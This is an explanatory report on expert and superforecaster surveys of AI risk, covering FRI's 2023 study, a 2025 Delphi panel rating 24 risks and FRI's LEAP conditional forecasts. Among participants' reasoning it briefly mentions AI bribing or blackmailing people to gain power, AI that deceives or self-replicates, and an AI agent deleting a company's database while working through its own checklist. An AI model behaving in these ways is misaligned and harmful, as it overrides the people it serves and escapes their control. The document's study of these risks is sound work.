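The groups placed most of the risk at very different times. The concerned group put about 90% of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics put 19% of theirs there. The skeptics did spread their probability more evenly, as Rosenberg and colleagues say, but the periods differ greatly in length. The skeptics' figures amount to about 0.10 percentage points a year until 2100, 0.12 a year in the following century and 0.02 a year after that, so they seem to have thought the 22nd century the most dangerous.

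One skeptic, with the alias James, explained why a forecast ending later than 2100 would give a different answer. James expected general AI to arrive later than the concerned group thought, then to need time to become misaligned and a long time to kill everyone, so most of this would happen after 2100.

The figures also imply opposite views of a world that reaches 2100 unharmed. For the concerned group, 5 of the 40 points remain, out of the 65% chance of getting that far:

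(40 − 35) / (100 − 35) ≈ 8%

For the skeptics the same calculation gives:

(30 − 7.6) / (100 − 7.6) ≈ 24%

Both results are rough because they combine medians from different questions. Still, the skeptics appear to have considered the centuries after 2100, if humanity reaches them safely, about three times as dangerous as the concerned group did. The concerned group treated AI mainly as a danger of this century, while the skeptics seemed to see it more as a lasting hazard.

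### How far the groups agree

FRI takes these results as substantial evidence that the two groups disagree less about longer periods and a wider set of harms. This conclusion depends partly on how one measures disagreement.

| Question | Concerned group | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
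| Any of the six within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Widening the set of harms reduces the ratio between the two estimates from 167 to 4.6 but increases the gap in percentage points. Only lengthening the period reduces both. The agreement over the longer period would therefore be little help to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing AI disasters this century, because it would still have to choose between 35% and 7.6%.

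Many skeptics thought it extremely hard to kill every last person, so they might have agreed with the concerned group about disasters that killed most people. To check this, FRI also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics.

The skeptics thought this outcome was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, but the groups' estimates still differed by 31 percentage points. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only a small part of the groups' disagreement.

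A skeptic with the alias Blake gave 1.5%, rather than a lower figure, because Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that almost any catastrophe short of an asteroid strike would involve it. For instance, someone might use AI to design a lethal virus, or AI might upset the balance of power and lead to a nuclear war. Such cases could count under FRI's rules, which treat AI as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe that the event would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. The 1% therefore includes catastrophes in which AI plays a part without turning against people.

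The concerned group's 32% also provides a check on its other answers. If the world population had grown to ten billion, losing 60% of it would leave four billion, about half the 2023 level. Nearly every event of this kind would therefore fall under one of the survey's first four outcomes. The group's medians for those four add up to only 20.5%, which is further evidence that adding medians understates how worried the group was.

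FRI chose participants because they disagreed about extinction by 2100, and this could have produced some of the apparent agreement. People picked for their extreme answers to one question will usually be closer together on other questions, whatever the subject. A random sample of AI experts and superforecasters might not show the same narrowing.

It is also unclear what the groups agree about. FRI asked about the later periods only for the six outcomes combined, so the skeptics' 20% for 2200 to 3023 could be mostly extinction, mostly oppression or a mix. The groups clearly had different disasters in mind for the period up to 2100, and may have for later centuries too.

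The spread of answers gives the best support for FRI's interpretation. The concerned group's 60% for "never" lies within the middle half of the skeptics' answers, so roughly a quarter of the skeptics must have thought a bad outcome over a thousand years at least as likely as the median concerned participant did. The overlap is weaker in the other direction, as about three quarters of the concerned group were more pessimistic than the median skeptic. But someone reading about a 0.12% risk of catastrophe would hardly expect several skeptics to put the long-run chance of severe harm from AI at 40% or more.

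### Small groups and uncertain answers

With eleven people in a group, the median is one person's answer, so removing a single participant can change it. In the concerned group's final forecasts of existential catastrophe, removing one participant from the upper half would lower the median from 20% to 19%, and removing one from the lower half would raise it to 25%. The medians for individual outcomes in the eleven-outcome survey were probably just as sensitive, especially where opinions were far apart.

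Some of the medians come from even fewer people. FRI discarded one skeptic's answers to outcomes 5 to 8 because that person answered before it corrected an error in the question's wording. Two concerned participants and five skeptics left "Other" blank even though their remaining answers didn't add up to 100%, so the skeptics' median of 1% for that outcome comes from six people. The missing answers would have shown whether those skeptics thought the list left out the futures they expected.

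The survey was also a side project in a study about questions for 2030. That study offers some evidence that participants' answers could change a good deal with more thought. FRI asked twice about two escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030, suggesting about ten minutes the first time and about an hour the second. In the quick version, the concerned group saw such disasters as one of the strongest warning signs of an existential catastrophe. In the longer version, the median concerned participant thought the disasters would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Individual forecasts of such a catastrophe, assuming the disasters happened, ranged from 6% to 90%. Answers about the year 3023 were probably no steadier.

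These problems make small differences in the outcome table hard to interpret. The concerned group gave 12% to powerful AI never arriving and the skeptics gave 10%, which is best read as no difference. The groups differed much more on extinction that AI causes intentionally (12% versus 0.02%) and on undeployed AI (4% versus 20.4%). Rounding or a single participant can't explain gaps that large, but they reflect the views of only 22 selected people in the spring of 2023.

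### What the skeptics expected instead

The skeptics' median probability that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Yet they expected few disasters, and their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450. To find out why, Rosenberg and colleagues reviewed the skeptics' written reasons and held follow-up calls with three of them.

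Under FRI's definition, "powerful AI" could still fall short in up to 5% of economically relevant domains, and the skeptics thought this remainder could matter a great deal. They compared it with self-driving cars, which struggled for years with rare situations. They also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than intellectual ones. An AI might be brilliant at analysis but still depend on people to run mines, factories and power stations.

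Some skeptics expected AI to run short of useful training data. Two of them said gains from reading text would be limited, and that they would revise their views if AI learned from sensory data as people do.

Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots to gain power, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or achieve many of its goals through computer systems. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, which would shorten the time between powerful AI and AI far more capable than people. If that happened, the remaining 5% of domains would not protect anyone for long.

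The skeptics found several futures plausible. AI might remain a tool, with effects comparable to the internet's. It might act more independently but still benefit people, either because it shared human values or because people or other AI systems kept it under control.

Apart from the extinction outcomes and flourishing, the two groups differed most on the chance that people develop powerful AI but do not deploy it widely. The skeptics put this at 20.4% and the concerned group at 4%. The skeptics also gave a 10% chance that powerful AI never arrives, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it will be in wide use by 2100. The corresponding figure for the concerned group is 84%.

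FRI did not separate high costs from a collective refusal, so the 20.4% does not show how much political restraint the skeptics expected. Their comments suggest that slow adoption was one reason. A skeptic with the alias Ash argued that people take longer than forecasters think to adopt a completely new function, and Blake said old technologies often survive because people are attached to them.

The skeptics disagreed among themselves about regulation. One lowered their forecast of catastrophe after concluding that restrictions on open-source work would probably make AI progress stagnate. Another raised theirs slightly because AI might become so useful that people couldn't live without it, making them less likely to regulate it or keep it out of dangerous settings. The skeptics were similarly divided on the likelihood of widespread refusal or failure to deploy powerful AI. About a quarter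 thought it no more likely than the concerned group's 4%, which was within the middle half of the skeptics' answers.

### A shorter list

In April 2023, the month in which FRI's project began, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published a list of their own in the essay *Five Worlds of AI*. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has since based a question on it. The five worlds are:

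- **AI-Fizzle**, in which progress runs out of steam and AI matters less than people expected.
- **Futurama**, in which AI changes life about as much as the industrial revolution did, remains a tool and does more good than harm.
- **AI-Dystopia**, which has similar technology, but where surveillance, job losses and inequality make life worse.
- **Singularia**, in which AI improves itself far beyond human abilities and treats people kindly.
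- **Paperclipalypse**, in which AI of that kind destroys humanity.

Aaronson and Barak distinguish between a good world in which people use AI as a tool, which they call Futurama, and a good world run by superhuman AI, which they call Singularia. Both could count as flourishing in FRI's survey, but the difference matters to anyone who cares about human control as well as happiness.

The shorter list has gaps too. It has no obvious place for a future in which people build powerful AI but decline to use it, to which the skeptics gave a fifth of their probability, or for a disaster that kills half of humanity and leaves the rest to rebuild. It also lacks numerical thresholds, so two forecasters could expect the same mixture of cheap medicine, mass surveillance and unemployment, but one might call it Futurama and the other AI-Dystopia.

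## Rating many separate harms

Some researchers ask about each harm separately instead of having people divide 100% among mutually exclusive futures, because harms such as mass surveillance and mass unemployment could easily occur in the same decade.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about 24 risks. On average, the specialists gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. But "catastrophic" here can mean $100 billion in losses, about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

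### The panel and its questions

The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, panellists see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. This panel answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panellists completed all three rounds.

Panellists needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Universities were the most common employers, and only nine panellists worked at frontier AI companies.

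The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. These 24 range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. Panellists rated the severity of risks only in areas where they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Panellists judged how likely each of five levels of harm was "to occur from [Risk Name] over the next 5 years (2025-2030)", according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*. For each risk, they split 100 points among the five levels, and the split for one risk did not constrain the split for another.

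The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
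| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven areas were infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy.

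Panellists assessed each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### How panellists revised their answers

In the later rounds, panellists saw other people's comments, a summary of those comments and charts of the group's ratings. Their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

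Some participants did change their minds. One raised their severity scores for competition between AI developers after reading comments that traced serious accidents to companies cutting corners on safety. Another had thought schools and universities were barely vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems, but rated them "highly vulnerable" after considering how many AI tools now handle student records.

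Other panellists read the same material and did not change their views. One objected to an argument in the summary about AI that pursues its own goals, which held that AI has no true goals. The panellist replied that an AI agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own checklist has, for practical purposes, pursued a goal that conflicts with a human one.

Saeri and colleagues chose the published comments to illustrate different lines of reasoning, so the comments don't show how often panellists revised their answers. The panel did not converge on severity. Typical answers were around "substantial" harm, but panellists disagreed sharply about how many points to put on "catastrophic".

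### The results

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The last column is the average probability of catastrophic harm with pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
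| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Under 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities that could enable mass harm, such as deception, weapons design or self-replication. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

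The first three risks tie on average severity but not on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose one panellist gives the five levels 5%, 10%, 35%, 30% and 20%, from negligible to catastrophic. The average severity is:

0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

A second panellist who splits the points evenly between "substantial" and "severe", giving catastrophe no chance, also gets 3.5. The average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although either step can multiply the number of deaths by thousands. The catastrophic column is more useful for anyone worried mainly about the worst cases.

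The intervals show roughly how much the averages might shift with a different sample of similar specialists. They don't measure whether such specialists are right. They are wide enough to make the order of the five risks uncertain, and the interval for false information extends below 10%. With another panel, the count of 18 could have been a little higher or lower.

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%). Competitive dynamics fell by about ten points to 7%, and AI misalignment fell by eight points to 9%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or higher.

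Environmental harm is surprising in this group because it was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. Panellists may have thought cheap measures would do little about the energy and resources that data centres consume. But it also had the fewest raters, so a few pessimists could have moved the average.

The size of a fall is hard to interpret. Panellists may have considered races between developers easier to fix than pollution, or they may have expected some fixes to be under way already. A risk that starts higher also has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. They also kept the description of mitigations short, so one panellist might have pictured voluntary safety tests and another a licensing law.

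In separate ratings, the panel judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It gave most responsibility for addressing these risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

### What counts as catastrophic

A single threshold covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such a dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. A panellist who thought about money could reasonably give a far higher answer than one who thought about deaths, and the published average combines both kinds of answer.

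The financial threshold is especially easy to reach. One panellist imagined a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, losing a year's work:

1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion

The same panellist noted that this could happen in a benign or even flourishing future. Such a future could count among the best outcomes listed in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, but here it would be at the threshold of catastrophe.

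The question also doesn't make clear whether losses should be added up over time or must come from a single disaster. Several commenters put the threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably because that makes $100 billion over five years, and concluded that AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks had already passed it. On this reading, the right answer for fraud would be close to 100%. Someone who pictured a single disaster would give a much lower probability.

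After pilot tests, the research team raised the threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion because some risks already caused more than that in damage each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" but too small for "catastrophic". At least one panellist asked how to classify such a loss.

Another panellist asked what the harm should be compared with. Their example was a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who may then miss out on transplants. If the realistic alternative is an expensive test that those patients would never receive, it isn't obvious how many deaths to blame on the formula.

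The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities can't be compared with forecasts of mass death because its threshold is so much lower. FRI's 2022 tournament required about 800 million deaths for a catastrophe, some 800 times the panel's threshold, and Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from such tournaments. They found their own figures broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard by which 20% and 2% would roughly agree.

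In a footnote, they describe the percentages as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and 10% as a reference level for comparing risks. They warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below that level. In their discussion, however, they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. The guidelines they cite for this include two on the safety of American dams. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public page, states in one headline, without any of this caution, that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability.

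It is safer to rely on the footnote, because dam engineers can draw on a long record of dams that failed and dams that held, and their guidelines don't count a year of unemployment among programmers as a catastrophe. The panel's answers are good evidence that AI risk specialists worry about a wide range of harms, but they don't establish that any particular harm exceeds a limit borrowed from another industry.

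The panel was probably also more worried than AI experts in general, since some panellists had nominated themselves and each rated only their own subjects. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, but preferred specialists to superforecasters because few generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart.

### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be summed

Adding the probabilities of separate risks doesn't give the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. Eighteen risks at 10% or more would add up to at least 180%, which is higher than any probability can be. The same applies to the five risks in the results table, even though their total, 89.9%, is below 100%.

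Suppose that one person held all five of the panel's averages. If the five catastrophes could never happen together, the chance of at least one would indeed be 89.9%. If they were independent, it would be:

1 − (0.785 × 0.834 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.872) ≈ 63%

If the other four only ever happened alongside a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%. The five answers are compatible with any chance from 21.5% to 89.9%, depending on how much the risks overlap.

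The categories overlap a lot. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon that killed two million people, the deaths would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. They might also count under competitive dynamics, if a developer had rushed the system out to beat a rival, and under governance failure, if regulators had let it happen. Adding the categories together could therefore count this one event four times.

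Panellists dealt with such chains of causes in different ways. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% under business as usual, because it leads directly to other harms such as racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because other risks on the list better captured its consequences. Both approaches are sensible, but when panellists follow different rules, their average answer is hard to interpret even for a single risk.

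Another problem is that different people rated different risks. The 21.5% and the 18.0% come from overlapping but different groups, so the full set of estimates may not resemble any one panellist's views. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring from their results that it is high. They could easily have added a direct question, like the one FRI asked in 2023 about its six bad outcomes.

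The highest single figure is also less reliable as a minimum than it looks, because the panel's averages are affected by every ambiguity in the word "catastrophic". These ambiguities matter somewhat less for ranking risks, although they still push up the ranking of risks whose costs are easy to count in dollars.

### The trouble with AI welfare

One of the 24 risks was that people might mistreat AI systems capable of suffering. None of the ten areas of harm included AI systems as potential victims, so panellists were instructed to use and adapt the human rights column. The list of those who might be vulnerable had no entry for AI either.

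Panellists could not agree on what they were rating, and two of them rated harm to different victims. One thought there was a more than 99.999% chance that the risk amounted to nothing, but that in the remaining cases the suffering might exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. A five-level scale can't express this view, because that outcome would fall in the same top level as a $100 billion loss. The other thought today's AI was very probably incapable of welfare, and worried that people would make harmful decisions because they believed it was capable of it.

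Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and caution against reading its low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. But they still include it when they state that all 24 risks stayed above 5% with mitigations. It would be more consistent to limit that claim to the other 23.

### Ratings of concern

Other surveys ask how worried people are without asking for probabilities. In one such question, the Delphi study let all 272 panellists choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

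The ranking of concerns also differed from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. This may be partly because everyone could choose it as a concern, but only those who claimed relevant expertise had rated its severity. Panellists may also worry about a slow loss of judgement and independence that isn't measured in deaths or financial losses.

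In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. The share answering "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 79% for the manipulation of public opinion. It was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality.

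These percentages are shares of researchers, who can be concerned about a harm for different reasons. A researcher might be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are already common, and equally concerned about engineered viruses because even a small chance of a pandemic is frightening. The results don't distinguish between these reasons. So the 73% for authoritarian control means that most researchers think it deserves serious attention, but not necessarily that they consider it likely.

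These scenarios are hard to match to the Delphi categories by label alone. The Delphi study's "false information" covers errors that AI spreads inadvertently, while deliberate campaigns fall under a separate risk that also includes surveillance. "Power centralization" covers any concentration of power and resources that leaves the benefits unfairly distributed, including concentration in a few very rich companies, so its 18.0% is not an estimate of the chance of dictatorship.

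The World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, ranks AI alongside other global risks. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for severity over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. Misinformation and disinformation, a separate entry to which AI contributes, ranked second over two years and fourth over ten.

The jump from 30th to fifth suggests that respondents see AI as a growing danger relative to others on the list, but a rank doesn't show how likely they think a harm is. AI could have climbed because people became more worried about it or less worried about something else, and a risk in fifth place might be slightly or far less severe than the one in first.

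## Harms short of extinction under slow and rapid AI progress

The likelihood of most harms depends on how capable AI becomes, and forecasters disagree about that. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) therefore answers some questions more than once, each time assuming a different level of AI progress by 2030. In a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The survey also covered smaller disasters, authoritarian government, cybercrime and restrictions on new AI models.

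### Who is on the panel

FRI launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years, asking five or six questions each time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI wanted experts policymakers were likely to consult, so it approached highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models and staff at well-known think tanks.

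It compares their answers with those of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had already taken part in demanding FRI studies. FRI weights the public answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, income and party, but people who volunteer for long forecasting surveys may still differ from the population in other ways.

An expert who answers every survey for a year earns $2,000, and FRI offers prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, or about eight minutes a question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. LEAP has many more participants than FRI's 2023 study, but they have spent much less time on each question.

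About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on FRI's main recruitment lists had completed a survey by then. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. FRI defines such ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risks. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of invitees.

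Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and their main results hardly changed. However, the first three surveys were mostly about AI's abilities and adoption, and ties to effective altruism could affect forecasts of catastrophe more.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responds. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's eighth survey repeated a question from the first about AI's impact on society by 2040. On a scale where 8 means an impact like electricity's and 9 means one like agriculture's, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

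### Three versions of 2030

The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary for the same time.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
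| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Quick improvements to technologies such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research completed in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize standard |
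| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Murphy and colleagues describe the slow-progress scenario as a plateau close to current levels, but it includes AI that can do half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. The median expert's 2% forecast therefore applies to a world with a good deal of capable AI.

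Each scenario also combines abilities that may not arrive together. By 2030, AI might outperform every human programmer while household robots still struggle with dishwashers, and panellists would have to decide which description fitted best overall. This combination matters for forecasts of catastrophe because several skeptics in the 2023 study thought people would stay fairly safe as long as AI needed them for physical work. In the rapid scenario that protection is largely gone, because robots also match or exceed people at physical tasks.

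### Combining the scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A global catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years, a definition close to the one used in FRI's 2022 tournament. The table shows the median expert's probability that such a catastrophe happens and is AI-related.

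| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

These are conditional forecasts, so a forecaster's overall probability of catastrophe also depends on how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose someone gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. Suppose this person also puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, 4% and 10% in the three cases. The weights and the 4% are invented for the example. The overall probability is:

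0.30 × 2% + 0.50 × 4% + 0.20 × 10% = 4.6%

Rapid progress is the least likely scenario here, but it contributes 2 of the 4.6 percentage points, or 43% of the risk. If impressive new AI models then led the forecaster to change the weights to 10%, 40% and 50%, the total would rise:

0.10 × 2% + 0.40 × 4% + 0.50 × 10% = 6.8%

This person has become more worried without changing their mind about how dangerous AI would be in any scenario. An ordinary survey would record only the rise from 4.6% to 6.8%.

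On average, LEAP's experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid description in 2030 and 28% the slow one. These figures are predicted shares of a vote, so they can't be used to weight the scenarios by probability. FRI at first reported them as probabilities.

The medians also don't show how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that, across the questions in LEAP's first three surveys that let people express their uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. For example, a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Experts probably disagree at least as much about the chance of 800 million people dying.

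Conditional forecasts are also harder to check than ordinary ones, since researchers can score them only if the condition comes true. For example, if 2030 resembles the rapid scenario, researchers won't be able to score the 2% estimate for the slow one.

### What the difference between slow and rapid means

In the table, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. This difference does not show how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because whatever makes progress rapid may also make AI dangerous for other reasons. FRI claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

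Imagine two equally likely kinds of world. In a reckless world, companies race one another, progress is rapid 90% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 11% at any speed. In a careful world, progress is rapid only 10% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% at any speed. Someone who learns that progress was rapid can infer that they probably live in the reckless world, so their estimate of the risk should be:

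0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

If progress was slow, it should be:

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These are the panel's two figures, but in this example speed has no effect on the risk. A government that slowed progress, for instance by taxing computer chips, would not reduce the risk unless it also made companies more careful.

The example is extreme. In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. Speed itself probably accounts for some of the eight-point difference, but the forecasts can't show how much.

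By 2100, people will have lived with very capable AI for about seventy years in the rapid scenario, but possibly for decades less in the slow one. In LEAP's eighth survey, experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

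Between 2050 and 2100, the experts' median probability of catastrophe rises by one percentage point after slow progress and by five after rapid progress. If slow progress only postponed the danger, this gap should start to narrow once powerful AI arrives, but it widens. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but the experts seem to think either that extra time in the 2020s brings lasting safety or that slow progress by 2030 is a sign that AI will stay weaker for decades.

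Some panellists doubted that any AI disaster would kill as many as 10% of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures first. Others were less confident that this would happen.

Rapid progress could bring benefits as well as a higher risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next LEAP survey, which asked about benefits at different levels of progress.

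### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

FRI also asked how likely a catastrophe of this size is by 2100 from any cause, such as AI, nuclear war or a natural pandemic. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put this at 15%, of which an AI-related catastrophe would account for 10 percentage points.

FRI calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent and then took the median of those shares, rather than dividing one median by another. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

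From these figures, the other risks come to roughly 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points in the rapid scenario. In the slow scenario, if AI's 2% is about 30% of the total, the total is roughly 6.7%, which again leaves about 5 points. So the panel seems to expect rapid AI progress to add its own dangers without greatly changing the others. This is a little surprising, because very capable AI might help prevent disasters such as pandemics. Any such benefit may be too small to appear in rough medians, or panellists may have expected other effects to cancel it out.

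The panellists' reasons suggest that the share of catastrophes they attributed to AI depended partly on how they assigned causes, as Blake's forecast did in the 2023 study. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Panellists who gave it a smaller share thought the main dangers other than AI would exist with or without it.

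### A disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage

FRI also asked how likely AI was to cause a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Experts and superforecasters also said when they would expect the event if it happened, and gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the overall probabilities gives a rough forecast for each date. For experts in 2035:

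0.62 × 50% = 31%

The same calculation gives experts about 16% for 2031. Superforecasters come out slightly higher, at about 18% for 2031 and 35% for 2035.

The two thresholds differ greatly in severity. A serious coach crash or the loss of one small airliner could kill 50 people, whereas few disasters in history have cost $100 billion. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, a $100 billion loss would be "catastrophic", but 50 deaths would be only "substantial". Most of the 62% probably reflects events that meet the lower threshold, so the figure can't be compared with the Delphi panel's probabilities of catastrophe.

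It is also much higher than the 5% chance that the median expert gives, even if progress is rapid, to a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050. An expert can consistently think that a deadly AI accident is likely and a global catastrophe unlikely.

Panellists most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. Autonomous or AI-enabled military systems came next. Fewer panellists named transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The most common expectations do not require AI to have goals of its own, since a badly tested program controlling a power grid could cause such an event.

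The public's figure may be much lower partly because the public expects AI to be used less, which would give it fewer opportunities to cause accidents. In an earlier survey, the median member of the public predicted that generative AI would assist with 10% of US working hours by 2030, while the median expert predicted 18%.

### Democracies that become authoritarian

Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. FRI asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. When it specified no AI scenario, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at about two.

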